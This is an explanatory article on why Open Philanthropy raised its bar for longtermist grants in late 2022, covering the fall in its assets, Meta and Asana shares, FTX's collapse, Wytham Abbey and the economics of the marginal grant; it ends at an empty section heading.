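# Open Philanthropy's higher bar for longtermist grants after the FTX collapse in late 2022

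## What were Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the grantmaking bar?

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI safety, paused most new longtermist grants, which aim to protect humanity's long-run future. Its available assets had lost almost half their value that year, and the FTX Future Fund, the other large funder of the same work, had just collapsed. Open Philanthropy resumed grantmaking around the turn of the year with a higher bar. Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, estimated in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) that only about 55 percent of its longtermist money from the previous 18 months would have met the new bar.

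### Who held the money and who chose the grants

Most of the money belonged to a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook (now Meta) and later the software company Asana, and Tuna had been a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. They founded their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, according to Open Philanthropy's biography of Tuna. They intend to spend the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, a commitment Coefficient Giving (2025) repeated when it changed its name from Open Philanthropy. Donors with that plan can afford almost any single grant, so they have to consider whether the same dollars would do more good elsewhere or later.

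Good Ventures has no employees. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, it relies on the research and recommendations of Open Philanthropy's staff. Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in 2017. Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who both helped found it, ran it together in 2022. Berger oversaw the work on global health and related causes, and Karnofsky oversaw the longtermist work.

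As Open Philanthropy later described its process, an investigator, often the program officer for the field, first spends one to three months developing a proposal with the applicant. The investigator then writes up the case and decides with senior leadership whether to give it "conditional approval". If it is approved, Open Philanthropy formally recommends the grant to an outside funder such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does legal checks and makes the final decision. Open Philanthropy's recommendation almost always settled the outcome. Funders made over 99.5 percent of the more than 3,500 grants it had recommended, and most of the exceptions fell through because the grantee cancelled.

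Senior staff left much of the judgment to program officers. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a "50/40/10 rule" that applied as of 2017. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40 percent, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. Program officers could spend the remaining 10 percent at their own discretion, subject to basic checks for risk. In such a system, a funding standard works only if each investigator can apply it themselves.

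Tuna and Moskovitz still decide how much of their wealth goes to each broad purpose, and both sit on Open Philanthropy's board, which Tuna chairs. Staff began reviewing that split at the end of 2022, and *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) explained that the review was meant to end in a recommendation to the couple. Their involvement in individual grants has varied. In the earliest days, getting a grant approved meant emailing Tuna. Staff later made many decisions alone, but by 2024 the couple had become more involved again, and Berger warned that some decisions would now reflect their input.

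The broad purposes came in two portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing covered charities recommended by GiveWell, farm animal welfare, scientific research, housing policy and several other fields. The longtermist portfolio had three areas:

- Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence, which paid for technical safety research and work on AI policy;
- Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness;
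- Effective Altruism Community Growth, which supported the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and in particular tried to draw people into careers in AI safety and biosecurity.

Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that roughly 70 percent of all funding through 2022 had gone to Global Health and Wellbeing and 30 percent to longtermist work. Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021. It renamed the longtermist portfolio Global Catastrophic Risks in 2023, because staff had come to think that AI and engineered pandemics could kill many people soon, and that "longtermist" obscured this.

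### A bar without a number

Grantmakers use "the bar" to mean the lowest value for money at which they will make a grant. Berger wrote that, as of 2024, the bar in Global Health and Wellbeing required each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which is equivalent to buying a year of healthy life for about $50. The calculation assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that the benefit of extra money depends on its size relative to what a person already has. Giving $2,000 to someone on $50,000 therefore counts the same as giving $20 to someone on $500, since each adds 4 percent. With a numerical bar, a program officer can judge a malaria grant and a lobbying campaign for cleaner air by the same standard, at least roughly.

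Nothing comparable existed on the longtermist side. Karnofsky said in November 2022 that there was no "crisp formalization" of the bar, only general guidance to grantmakers about which sorts of request to fund generously, consider carefully or reject. This is because the effect of bed nets on deaths can be measured, whereas a fellowship for AI safety researchers is supposed to lower the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Coefficient Giving still considers formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative for such goals, and relies more on qualitative comparison and on ranking grants against each other.

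Claire Zabel, who led the team for longtermist community growth, defined the bar in a footnote to a report on the team's work, *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*. A grant was above the bar if it was, in expectation, a better use of funding than "the longtermist last dollar", meaning the least valuable dollar that the longtermist budget would ever pay out. The value of that dollar depends on how much money there will be and how many good projects will compete for it, so a change in either can push a grant below the bar even if the project stays the same. Because nobody had put a number on the last dollar's value, grantmakers had to judge it from their sense of how plentiful money was.

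Zabel also thought the grants above the bar varied enormously, estimating that the best tenth of her team's grantmaking did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. If that is even roughly right, total spending is a poor measure of what the portfolio achieved, and grantmakers could cut a large share of spending while losing a much smaller share of the benefit.

### The years of plenty

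Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in the longtermist areas grew more than sevenfold. The number of program staff in those areas only doubled, as Berger later noted with regret, so each had about three and a half times as much money to grant. Zabel's team, for example, committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. When she wrote in early 2022, the team of four had already committed more than $65 million for that year.

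People in the field spoke of a "funding overhang", meaning that donors had set aside more money for longtermist work than they could find good projects for. Berger confirms that the size and number of opportunities had historically limited longtermist spending more than money had. Zabel therefore said her team would spend less time evaluating requests, since most of what it wanted to fund would probably clear the bar anyway, and more time creating new things to fund, such as scholarships, early-career grants and money for university courses. In most cases it would also put "time-effectiveness" ahead of cost-effectiveness, paying more if that saved people in the field hours of work. Zabel's list of her mistakes included not making this change sooner and probably having asked grantees for too much information for too long.

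She expected her usual grants to be well above what she called the "(new) bar", and thought that lower standards would let in projects her team had not previously explored. So the bar had already dropped about eight months before the announcement that made it widely known.

Part of the reason was a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, whose money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had earlier run Open Philanthropy's grants for community growth. He and his colleagues launched the fund on 28 February 2022 with *Announcing the Future Fund*. They planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. By mid-June they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which about $20 million went to work on AI. FTX filed for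 bankruptcy in November. On 11 November, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) told grantees in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy's staff were predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight" as Berger put it, that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars in the same areas, more than a hundred times what it had handed out by June. So most of the money that disappeared in November had only been forecast. But a bar defined by the last dollar depends on forecasts, and Open Philanthropy had been making grants based on this one.

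### Wytham Abbey

The clearest example is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. Good Ventures records two grants totalling £17,324,697, about $23.2 million, to the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. The grants were to buy, renovate and run the house as a venue for conferences and retreats. Open Philanthropy committed the funds in November 2021, and the charity completed the purchase in April 2022.

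There was a plausible case for the grant. Zabel, who investigated it, had survey answers from about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, many of whom said that in-person events had strongly influenced them. Hiring a venue near Oxford or San Francisco often cost between $30,000 and $100,000 an event. Because the house could be resold, her team estimated the net cost in the low millions of dollars, well below the purchase price. Some people at Open Philanthropy had doubts about the upkeep and about whether enough suitable events would use the venue. But the team was then experimenting with saying yes by default to requests that were ready to go and fitted its priorities, because it believed it had plenty of money but limited grantmaker time.

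Berger wrote in 2024 that the proposal arrived when FTX was making huge commitments to the field, which made resources look more abundant "and lowered our own bar". But Open Philanthropy committed the money three months before the Future Fund opened to the public, so the prospect of FTX's money seems to have been enough to lower the bar.

After the collapse the bar rose, and Berger thought the grant would no longer have met it, but he did not think this alone made the grant a mistake. He argued that if a funder's expected resources halve and none of its past grants look worse as a result, it had been spending too timidly. He did regret not objecting to the grant as co-chief executive. He had seen no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself, and had missed how easily critics could turn an "effective altruist castle" into a symbol of hypocrisy that hurt people who had nothing to do with it.

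The two organisations had agreed at the outset that Open Philanthropy could ask for a sale if the venue wasn't cost-effective enough, and by March 2024 it had done so. Some people in the movement suspected that embarrassment had driven the decision. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation Lightcone and knows the economics of event venues well, argued in a comment on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* that selling made no financial sense if the house stood empty for years or sold at a steep discount. He said public relations looked like the real motive.

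The Open Philanthropy employee who had evaluated the venue replied in the same discussion. Looking at past events, he had found that the running costs alone clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would pay for the benefits under its current bar. Under the bar in force before November 2022, the venue "would have comfortably" passed. Reputation was among his ten most important considerations but not the top three, and it mattered mainly because some organisations might avoid the venue. He published no figures, and he admitted that a more favourable result would have led him to look harder at the wider reputational damage, which gives Habryka's suspicion some support. Still, he compared the two bars directly, using the same building, events and costs. His comparison also addresses the rival explanation that the project had simply gone worse than planned. A supporter of the original purchase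 conceded that he had underestimated staffing and maintenance, but the evaluator used the actual costs and found that the venue would still have passed the old bar.

The sale took until 11 November 2025. Effective Ventures gave the price as £6 million, and Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reports £5.95 million from the charity's accounts. That is over £11 million less than the two grants combined. Some of the difference was spent on renovation and several years of running costs, but the charity also sold the house for less than it had paid, and the estimate of a net cost in the low millions had depended on the resale.

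## How far did Open Philanthropy's assets fall, and how much was due to Meta?

Open Philanthropy reported the fall in its available assets as percentages and gave no dollar total. Its first figure, in early July 2022, was a loss of about 40 percent since the end of 2021 (Berger and Favaloro 2022, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*). Berger put the loss for the whole of 2022 at "almost half". In March 2024, Berger reported that the assets had recovered about half of their losses and were about 25 percent below their level at the end of 2021.

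If Open Philanthropy's assets at the end of 2021 are set to 100, they fell to about 60 by July 2022 and about 50 by the end of that year. They then recovered half the losses, which brought them back to about 75. That was a 50 percent gain on the end-of-2022 level, but a full recovery would have required a 100 percent gain.

In both earlier accounts, Open Philanthropy attributed the fall in assets to a decline in the stock market and said that the couple's plan to give away their wealth had not changed.

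### Meta's shares and the order of events

Meta's shares reached $382 in September 2021, according to TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $142 Billion Fortune Cut in Half* (2022). The company was then worth more than $1 trillion. On 3 February 2022, after Meta reported its first loss of users, the shares fell 26 percent in a day to $237.76. CBS News (2022) put the loss in value at about $237 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any listed company.

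Meta's shares fell sharply for a second time in the autumn, after the company announced a second straight quarter of falling revenue and warned of higher costs. They had already lost over 61 percent that year, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Shares Plummet Over Costs, Weak Forecast* (2022). On 27 October they fell nearly 25 percent to under $98, a price last seen in 2016 (Central Florida Public Media, *Facebook parent Meta is having a no-good, horrible day after dismal earnings*, 2022). Four days later they fell another 4.5 percent in morning trading (Fortune, 2022), and they bottomed out at about $89 in early November. They ended the year at about $120 and almost tripled during 2023.

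The table sets Meta's share price beside Open Philanthropy's assets, with both at 100 at the end of 2021.

| Date | Available assets | Meta's share price |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 100 | 100 |
| Early July 2022 | about 60 | about 50 |
| End of 2022 | about 50 | about 36 |
| Late March 2024 | about 75 | about 147 |

By July 2022, months before FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the assets had lost about 40 of the 50 points they would lose over the year. In November, Karnofsky said that none of the funds Open Philanthropy directed were invested in FTX or otherwise exposed to it, so the collapse did not directly reduce the assets.

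The fall in Meta's shares overlapped with FTX's collapse but began earlier. The shares hit their low about a week before FTX's bankruptcy, then rose by about a third before the end of December, so Open Philanthropy's assets were probably worth less when Karnofsky announced the pause than the end-of-year figure suggests. The Future Fund, the other large funder, launched 25 days after Meta's record one-day loss, so for most of 2022 Open Philanthropy's assets were shrinking while its staff expected the Future Fund to give more and more. In July the fall in assets led Open Philanthropy to trim a planned increase for GiveWell's charities, but it paused longtermist grants only after FTX failed.

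### What wealth estimates and tax filings leave out

Open Philanthropy gave no dollar figure, so people who wanted to know how much money was left turned to published estimates of Moskovitz's net worth. Karnofsky warned in November 2022 that these gave "a substantially understated picture" of the available resources, partly because they excluded money already in foundations. Moskovitz, however, replied on Twitter that Bloomberg's estimate looked pretty close, though it missed about $3 billion in foundation assets, and that the Forbes figure was about half of Bloomberg's.

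These two statements are more consistent than they seem. The Forbes estimate was badly misleading, while Bloomberg's was a few billion dollars too low. Both are also flawed as guides to giving, because when Moskovitz donates shares to his own foundation, his net worth falls but the money available for grants stays the same.

Good Ventures' tax filings cover the part that the wealth estimates omit. American private foundations file a yearly return called Form 990-PF, and ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page collects the main figures. The foundation's financial year ends in June:

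| End of June | Good Ventures' total assets |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.38 billion |
| 2022 | $4.00 billion |
| 2023 | $5.86 billion |
| 2024 | $7.94 billion |

The foundation's assets fell by about 9 percent in the year to June 2022, partly because it paid out about $344 million for charitable purposes and received $170 million in gifts. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about 40 percent over the last six of those 12 months.

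The difference comes from what the foundation owned. Good Ventures Foundation began the year to June 2023 with $881 million in company shares, about 22 percent of its assets, according to its *Form 990-PF*. More than half of its assets were in a category that includes private equity, private credit and hedge funds, and most of the rest were in bonds and cash. One technology company's bad quarter has little effect on a portfolio like that. The heavy losses must therefore have fallen mainly on the couple's personal wealth, which a foundation's tax return does not cover.

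The filings can also overstate gains in Open Philanthropy's available assets. Good Ventures' assets grew by $1.86 billion in the year to June 2023, but Moskovitz gave the foundation $1.91 billion that year, nearly all of it in listed shares that arrived on 15 June 2023. Open Philanthropy already counted his personal wealth among its available assets, so the gift did not increase the total.

### How heavily the assets depended on Meta

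Karnofsky and Berger both discussed Meta's role, but neither gave a number. Karnofsky named the fall in Meta's stock as one reason for having less capital, but added that it was "not as large a part of their portfolio as some seem to assume". Grantees were worried about losing their funding at the time, so he had some reason to reassure them. Sixteen months later, long after Meta's stock had recovered most of its loss, Berger wrote that "much — but by no means all" of the volatility came from Meta's share price. He was describing the swings in both directions since the start of 2022, so his remark doesn't tell us how much of the 2022 loss alone was due to Meta.

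The size of the fall fits what they both wrote. Open Philanthropy's assets fell by almost half, while Mark Zuckerberg, whose fortune consists largely of Meta shares and so depended more heavily on the company, lost about 70 percent. According to Fortune, he had lost $87.3 billion that year by the end of October 2022 and had $38.2 billion left.

Meta's shares fell about 64 percent in 2022. To account for half of Open Philanthropy's loss, or 25 of the 50 percentage points, they would have had to make up about 39 percent of its assets at the start of the year (25 ÷ 0.64), assuming that Moskovitz sold none during the year. If they made up a fifth, Meta would explain about a quarter of the loss.

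The nearest figures for Moskovitz's actual Meta holding are from mid-2023, in a CNBC interview with him that Newsio republished. He owned about $4.6 billion of Meta stock, out of a net worth of more than $12 billion. That was at most 38 percent of his personal wealth, and no more than about 30 percent of his and the foundation's combined assets. The percentage was probably higher at the end of 2021, because Meta's stock price was higher then and Moskovitz sold shares afterward. Meta may well have caused around half of the 2022 loss, but there isn't enough public data to be sure.

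The recovery in Meta's share price suggests that there were other large losses. By March 2024 Meta's shares were almost 50 percent above their price at the end of 2021, while Open Philanthropy's assets were still down 25 percent. Some of that gap arose because Moskovitz missed part of the rebound on any shares he had sold at low prices, and because Open Philanthropy had recommended well over $1 billion in grants since the start of 2022. But if Meta had caused nearly all of the fall, the assets should have come much closer to a full recovery.

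### Asana

Asana, which Moskovitz still ran at the time, is the obvious candidate for the missing losses. In 2021, Financial Advisor's *Facebook Co-Founder Moskovitz Builds A Second Fortune With Asana* valued his stake at almost $8 billion, after the shares had risen more than 250 percent in a few months. By mid-2023 the stake was worth about $2.6 billion, even though he had bought many more shares and the price had risen 66 percent since January. At the end of 2022, before that rise, the same shares would have been worth about $1.6 billion.

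That is a fall of more than $6 billion, which exceeds the value of his Meta stake in mid-2023. Some of the fall came before 2022, because Asana's shares peaked in late 2021 and may have fallen considerably by the end of that year. Even so, Asana must have been a major cause of the drop in Open Philanthropy's assets if Open Philanthropy counted the stake at its market price.

Asana's part in the fall is a strong inference from the size of the stake and the drop in the share price, but no one at Open Philanthropy has publicly confirmed it. Its explanations from 2022 and 2023 mention only the stock market, and Berger's 2024 review names only Meta. Good Ventures itself held just $37.9 million of Asana stock in June 2023, so nearly all of the loss on Asana, like most of the loss on Meta, would have been on shares Moskovitz held himself.

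### Selling Meta, buying Asana

According to Berger, Moskovitz continued to diversify gradually out of Meta during 2022 and 2023, leaving Open Philanthropy less exposed to Meta's share price, "but still somewhat." The June 2023 gift was probably part of this. Good Ventures did not name the company whose shares it received, but that year it sold about $2 billion of listed securities with a recorded cost of only $235 million, a gap typical of shares that a founder acquired when the company began.

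Those shares were much more likely Meta's than Asana's. All of Asana was worth only about $5 billion in mid-2023, and Moskovitz was adding to his stake. By 30 June, the foundation's list of shareholdings included hundreds of companies but not Meta. The largest holdings were Microsoft and Nvidia, at about $280 million each.

Moskovitz's personal wealth was also becoming more concentrated in Asana. He had owned about 36 percent of the company when it went public in 2020. By June 2023 he owned more than 51 percent and had a plan to buy up to 30 million more shares that year. He saw this as the best way to invest in support of his philanthropy, according to the CNBC interview. But it kept the grant budget tied to Asana's share price, which had fallen more than 80 percent from its peak.

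## Why does losing money, or another funder, raise the bar?

Four months before the pause, Berger and Favaloro explained how a fall in Open Philanthropy's assets should change what it funds. They were writing about GiveWell's charities, but their reasoning applies to any funder with more good requests than it can meet.

### The marginal grant

Suppose a funder could list every grant it might make over the next 50 years and knew how much good each would do per dollar. It would rank the grants from best to worst and set aside money for them in that order until the money ran out. The last grant it could afford is the marginal grant, and the good that grant does per dollar is the bar. Funding a grant below the bar would mean giving up a better one.

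Berger and Favaloro chose 50 years because Moskovitz and Tuna want to give their money away within their lifetimes. To compare grants from different years, they also had to account for investment returns. At 7 percent a year, $1 million grows to about $2 million in ten years, so a $1 million grant in 2022 ranks equally with a $2 million grant in 2032 that does the same amount of good.

If a funder ranks possible grants from best to worst and then loses money, it has to stop higher up the list. The last grant it can afford is then better than before, so the bar is higher. The grants that drop out are no worse than they were. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, projects just below today's bar for global health might still buy a year of healthy life for $55 or $60 instead of $50. The bar also rises if the funder has the same money but finds more strong projects, because these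 replace the weakest ones it had planned to fund.

Open Philanthropy simulated how the value of its future grants might change as its investments grew, other donors arrived and child mortality fell. For charities like those GiveWell recommends, the best policy in the simulation was to spend 8 to 10 percent of the relevant assets each year and set the bar at the level that produced that total. When the assets shrink, the annual budget shrinks too, and the bar has to rise so that fewer grants clear it.

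### Why bednets lose more than research

When the bar rises, a funder has to cut more if more of its grants are close to the bar. Berger and Favaloro compared two hypothetical charities. One distributes bednets, and its first $10 million is worth 1,100x, meaning each dollar does 1,100 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The next $10 million is worth 1,000x, since the charity can buy more nets for a place with slightly less malaria. The other charity researches malaria treatments. Its first $10 million is worth 2,000x, but the next is worth only 500x, because there may not be enough suitable scientists to hire.

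If the bar rises from 950x to 1,050x, the bednet charity loses its second $10 million, which is half its funding. The research charity's funding doesn't change, because its first $10 million is still far above the bar and its second was already far below it.

Berger and Favaloro described GiveWell's work as "highly elastic", meaning that its value per dollar falls only slowly as spending grows. Open Philanthropy had quantified this in a technical post in November 2021. It assumed that the value of the marginal dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ (total funding)^η, where a higher η (eta) means that returns diminish faster. For GiveWell's charities it used an η of 0.375, so doubling the funding lowers the value of the marginal dollar by 23 percent. It thought returns to research and advocacy were closer to logarithmic (an η of 1), where doubling the funding halves that value.

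The forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that funding the ranked list from the top produces the curve in this formula if the values on the list follow a power law (a few excellent grants and a rapidly growing number of weaker ones). Reversing the formula shows how much spending has to fall when the bar rises. With an η of 0.375, a 10 percent rise in the bar cuts spending by about 22 percent, compared with about 9 percent under logarithmic returns.

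### The $350 million decision

When markets were still high, Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, announced tentative plans to give $500 million a year to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022 and 2023. Open Philanthropy had just lowered its bar for these charities by about 20 percent, partly because its assets had grown and it expected more money from other donors. In its November 2021 technical post, it gave several reasons for that expectation, including the cryptocurrency boom and new billionaires who identified with effective altruism.

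By July 2022, Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen by 40 percent. Because GiveWell's work is so elastic, the same reasoning implied that its allocation should fall by more than that, to below $300 million, if nothing else had changed. But GiveWell had also found far more to fund than predicted. Open Philanthropy now expected at least $600 million of opportunities at least eight times as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people, up from an earlier estimate of about $430 million.

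With both changes included, the model's best bar was roughly 1,100x to 1,200x, up from about 1,000x. The model was consistent with giving GiveWell's charities anywhere from $250 million to $450 million, and Open Philanthropy chose $350 million. That was 30 percent below the plan but $50 million more than in 2021. Open Philanthropy kept to that figure, according to its review of the year.

The wide range mattered less than it might seem. Berger and Favaloro estimated that missing the ideal amount by $100 million would do only as much harm as wasting $5 million. Near the ideal allocation, a dollar does almost the same amount of good wherever it goes. Their estimate implies that the last dollar of a misplaced $100 million is about 10 percent less valuable than it should be, and that the average loss is half of that. Small errors in the bar therefore do little harm, at least for bednets. The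 same dollar error would do more harm in a portfolio whose returns fall more steeply.

Because of the shortfall, GiveWell also planned to increase its own bar from six times as cost-effective as cash transfers to ten times, and to pause investigations of grants that were clearly below the new level. In July 2022 it expected to find up to $750 million of grants that met the old bar, but to raise only $500 million to $600 million.

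### Losing a co-funder

Although Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, Karnofsky (2022) explained in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that the collapse would still raise Open Philanthropy's bar, because grantmakers would have to choose among many more projects and could fund only a smaller share of them. While the Future Fund was making grants, Open Philanthropy could pass over projects that the fund was going to pay for. After the collapse, it had to consider those projects too, and the good ones displaced its weakest grants.

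A project stranded by the collapse raises the bar only if it is better than Open Philanthropy's old marginal grant. Weaker projects just add to the number of applicants. Replying to Karnofsky, a commenter named Jakob argued that the stranded projects were unusually attractive, since people Open Philanthropy trusted had already vetted them and the work was under way. James Ozden answered that the Future Fund had chosen them when money was plentiful, so many might fall short of any sensible new standard. Both can be right, since some of the projects could be strong even if many were not.

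Berger approached the same problem through total funding in the field. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that the total benefit grows with the logarithm of total funding. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to total funding, so halving the funding doubles that value. Berger wrote that the collapse had cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half, so he expected the value of an additional dollar to more than double.

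To see how this loss combines with the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets, suppose the field expects 25 units of money, 10 from Open Philanthropy and 15 from FTX (the numbers are invented).

- If Open Philanthropy's 10 units halve and nothing else changes, 20 remain, and the marginal dollar becomes 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 times as valuable.
- If FTX's 15 units vanish and nothing else changes, 10 remain, and the marginal dollar becomes 2.5 times as valuable.
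- If both happen, 5 remain, and the marginal dollar becomes 5 times as valuable.

The combined effect is larger than the 3.1 given by multiplying the two separate effects, because Open Philanthropy's lost 5 units are a fifth of the field's money if FTX is still there, but half of it if FTX has gone. The size of each effect therefore depends on which loss comes first. In 2022 the assets fell first. In that order, the fall in assets multiplies the value of the marginal dollar by 1.25, and the collapse then multiplies it by another 4.

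### How far to trust the logarithm

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Open Philanthropy took it from a model by Cotton-Barratt, who proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems, such as a branch of research. People tend to solve the cheapest and most valuable problems first, so each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of extra progress. He pointed out that the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady pace while research spending grew exponentially, as the law predicts.

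He called it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, and expected it to fail at the very beginning and end of a field's life. Early on, returns may diminish more slowly. One study he cited, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones. AI safety was still a young field in 2022, so the square root may be the better guide. With square-root returns, the value of the marginal dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ √(total funding), and the invented example comes out much less dramatic:

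| What happens | Money left, out of 25 | Marginal value, logarithmic returns | Marginal value, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's money halves | 20 | 1.25 times | 1.12 times |
| FTX's money vanishes | 10 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Both | 5 | 5 times | 2.2 times |

On either assumption the bar goes up, and losing FTX matters more than losing half of Open Philanthropy's money. The size of the increase is much less certain. When Benjamin Todd asked whether the marginal longtermist grant now did two or three times as much good as before, Karnofsky replied that he had no good answer, because longtermist grants were so hard to value in absolute terms that his staff had only tried to rank them. Berger's "more than double" is therefore a rule of thumb applied to a forecast, and nobody has checked it against the grants.

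### More projects for the same money

Karnofsky's third reason for raising the bar was that the longtermist community had been growing and Open Philanthropy had been spending faster, and he expected both trends to continue. So the ranked list of possible grants was getting longer while the money to fund them was running down.

Berger later estimated that the set of longtermist projects above the bar had been growing by around 50 percent a year, though there were early signs of a slowdown. If the number of projects at every quality level grows at that rate and returns are logarithmic, one year's growth makes the marginal dollar 1.5 times as valuable, as would losing a third of the money. This growth could therefore have raised the bar substantially within a couple of years even if FTX had survived and Meta's shares had held their value.

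Berger also said he wanted to avoid "the rashness and profligacy" of some grantmaking in the FTX years, a reason unrelated to marginal grants. A funder might want to avoid careless spending even if its money came back, because such spending can damage a field's reputation and attract people who are mainly interested in the money.

### Why FTX mattered more than the fall in assets

The invented example assumed that Open Philanthropy would halve its longtermist budget if it lost half its assets. Open Philanthropy's own reasoning suggests a smaller cut. Berger argued that global health grants cluster around the bar, as the bednet grants do, while some longtermist grants are far above it and others far below. By that logic, a funder that loses half its assets should cut global health by more than half and longtermist work by less. Zabel's estimate of how widely her team's grants varied is consistent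 with this argument, although it covers only one part of the longtermist portfolio.

If Open Philanthropy had cut its longtermist budget by 30 percent instead of 50, its contribution in the example would fall from 10 to 7. The fall in assets would then make the marginal dollar only 1.14 times as valuable. FTX's collapse would multiply that value by another 3.1, so FTX would account for an even larger share of the increase.

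Open Philanthropy's later funding for global health is broadly consistent with this. Berger and Oehlsen (2023) announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations over three years, or $100 million a year, down from $350 million in 2022. That 71 percent cut was well above the percentage fall in assets. But it is not a clean test, because GiveWell had become better at attracting other donors and Open Philanthropy had found new programmes of its own that it expected to do more good.

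Open Philanthropy also roughly doubled its bar for global health, which Berger attributed to the fall in assets "along with other factors". The 2021 model used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's charities, which means that halving all the money available for that kind of work raises the value of the marginal dollar by only about 30 percent. If the model was right, the other factors must have been important.

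A funder with a single bar would have responded to FTX's collapse by moving money from global health to longtermist work until an extra dollar did equal good in both. Will Aldred proposed this in a comment on Karnofsky's announcement, because the collapse had left global health with a much larger share of the movement's money. Jonathan Paulson asked in reply whether Open Philanthropy had moved money the other way when FTX arrived as a funder. Another commenter, Tyler Johnston, looked through Open Philanthropy's grants database and saw no sign that it had.

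Open Philanthropy used one bar across its programmes for human health and income, but never for longtermist grants, because it divided its money among different views of what matters most, a policy it calls worldview diversification. Karnofsky expected FTX's collapse to cause no immediate changes to global health. Since no extra money was coming from that portfolio, the longtermist bar at first had to rise enough to account for the whole loss. Staff considered moving money between the portfolios in the review that began at the end of 2022, and concluded that the case for spending on catastrophic risks had become stronger.

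### Why only surprises should move the bar

A funder that plans 50 years ahead should already have counted the money it expects to gain or lose, so it might seem that a bad year should hardly affect the bar. Denkenberger, another commenter on Karnofsky's announcement, made a version of this objection. He argued that if the movement was going to keep producing billionaires, it could justify spending at the 2022 rate or even faster, despite the collapse.

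The premise is sound because a funder that is sure its bar will be higher next year is now making some grants that are worse than ones it will have to turn down later. It would do more good by saving that money, so it should raise its bar today. If it is sure the bar will be lower next year, it should lower the bar today and spend more. Jakob compared the bar to a martingale, a quantity whose best forecast is always its present value. He wasn't sure exactly which assumptions this needs, but thought it was a reasonable place to start.

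GiveWell followed this logic in July 2022, when it raised its bar as soon as it foresaw a shortage of money. Miranda Kaplan, a GiveWell staff member, explained that if GiveWell kept funding grants less than ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers, it might reach the end of the year with better grants left and no money to fund them.

Investment returns are an exception, because they allow the bar to drift predictably. In 2021 Open Philanthropy expected its bar for global health to fall by about 4 percent a year, largely because money it saved would grow. A slightly worse grant next year can then be as good a use of today's money as a better grant now.

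An unexpected change in funding, however, has to move the bar, and FTX's collapse was a very large one. Open Philanthropy's previous bar may have been right given its forecast of the Future Fund's giving, but it was too low once that forecast proved wrong.

How far the bar should jump depends on how much risk the funder had already allowed for. In the invented example, suppose FTX's expected 15 units were a three-in-four chance of 20 and a one-in-four chance of nothing. With logarithmic returns, a dollar that Open Philanthropy saves is worth 1/30 if FTX pays and 1/10 if it doesn't. A careful funder would set its bar at the weighted average, 1/20. A funder that ignored the risk and counted on 25 units in total would set it at 1/25, which is too low. When FTX fails, the careful funder's bar doubles, while the other funder's rises to 2.5 times its earlier level. If FTX had paid in full, the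 careful funder's bar would have fallen by a third. Weighted by their odds, this possible rise and fall cancel out, as they should if the bar is a martingale.

Berger reported Open Philanthropy's forecast but not the odds it gave to FTX failing, so there is no way to tell how much of the jump in its bar corrected an earlier mistake. Denkenberger's future billionaires would make the jump smaller but not remove it. If the example included another 25 units from donors yet to appear, losing FTX would leave 35 of 50 units and make the marginal dollar 1.4 times as valuable instead of 2.5 times. After the largest new donor disappeared, Open Philanthropy could have justified keeping its bar the same only if it had new reasons to expect more donors.

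The same argument weakens Karnofsky's third reason, the growth of the longtermist community. The fall in assets was also mostly a surprise, because stock prices are hard to predict, but the community had been growing for years and he expected it to keep growing. A carefully set bar would have allowed for that growth well before November 2022. But while Open Philanthropy's staff were counting on FTX, they had little reason to worry about running out of money for new projects.

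## What did the November 2022 pause stop, and when did it end?

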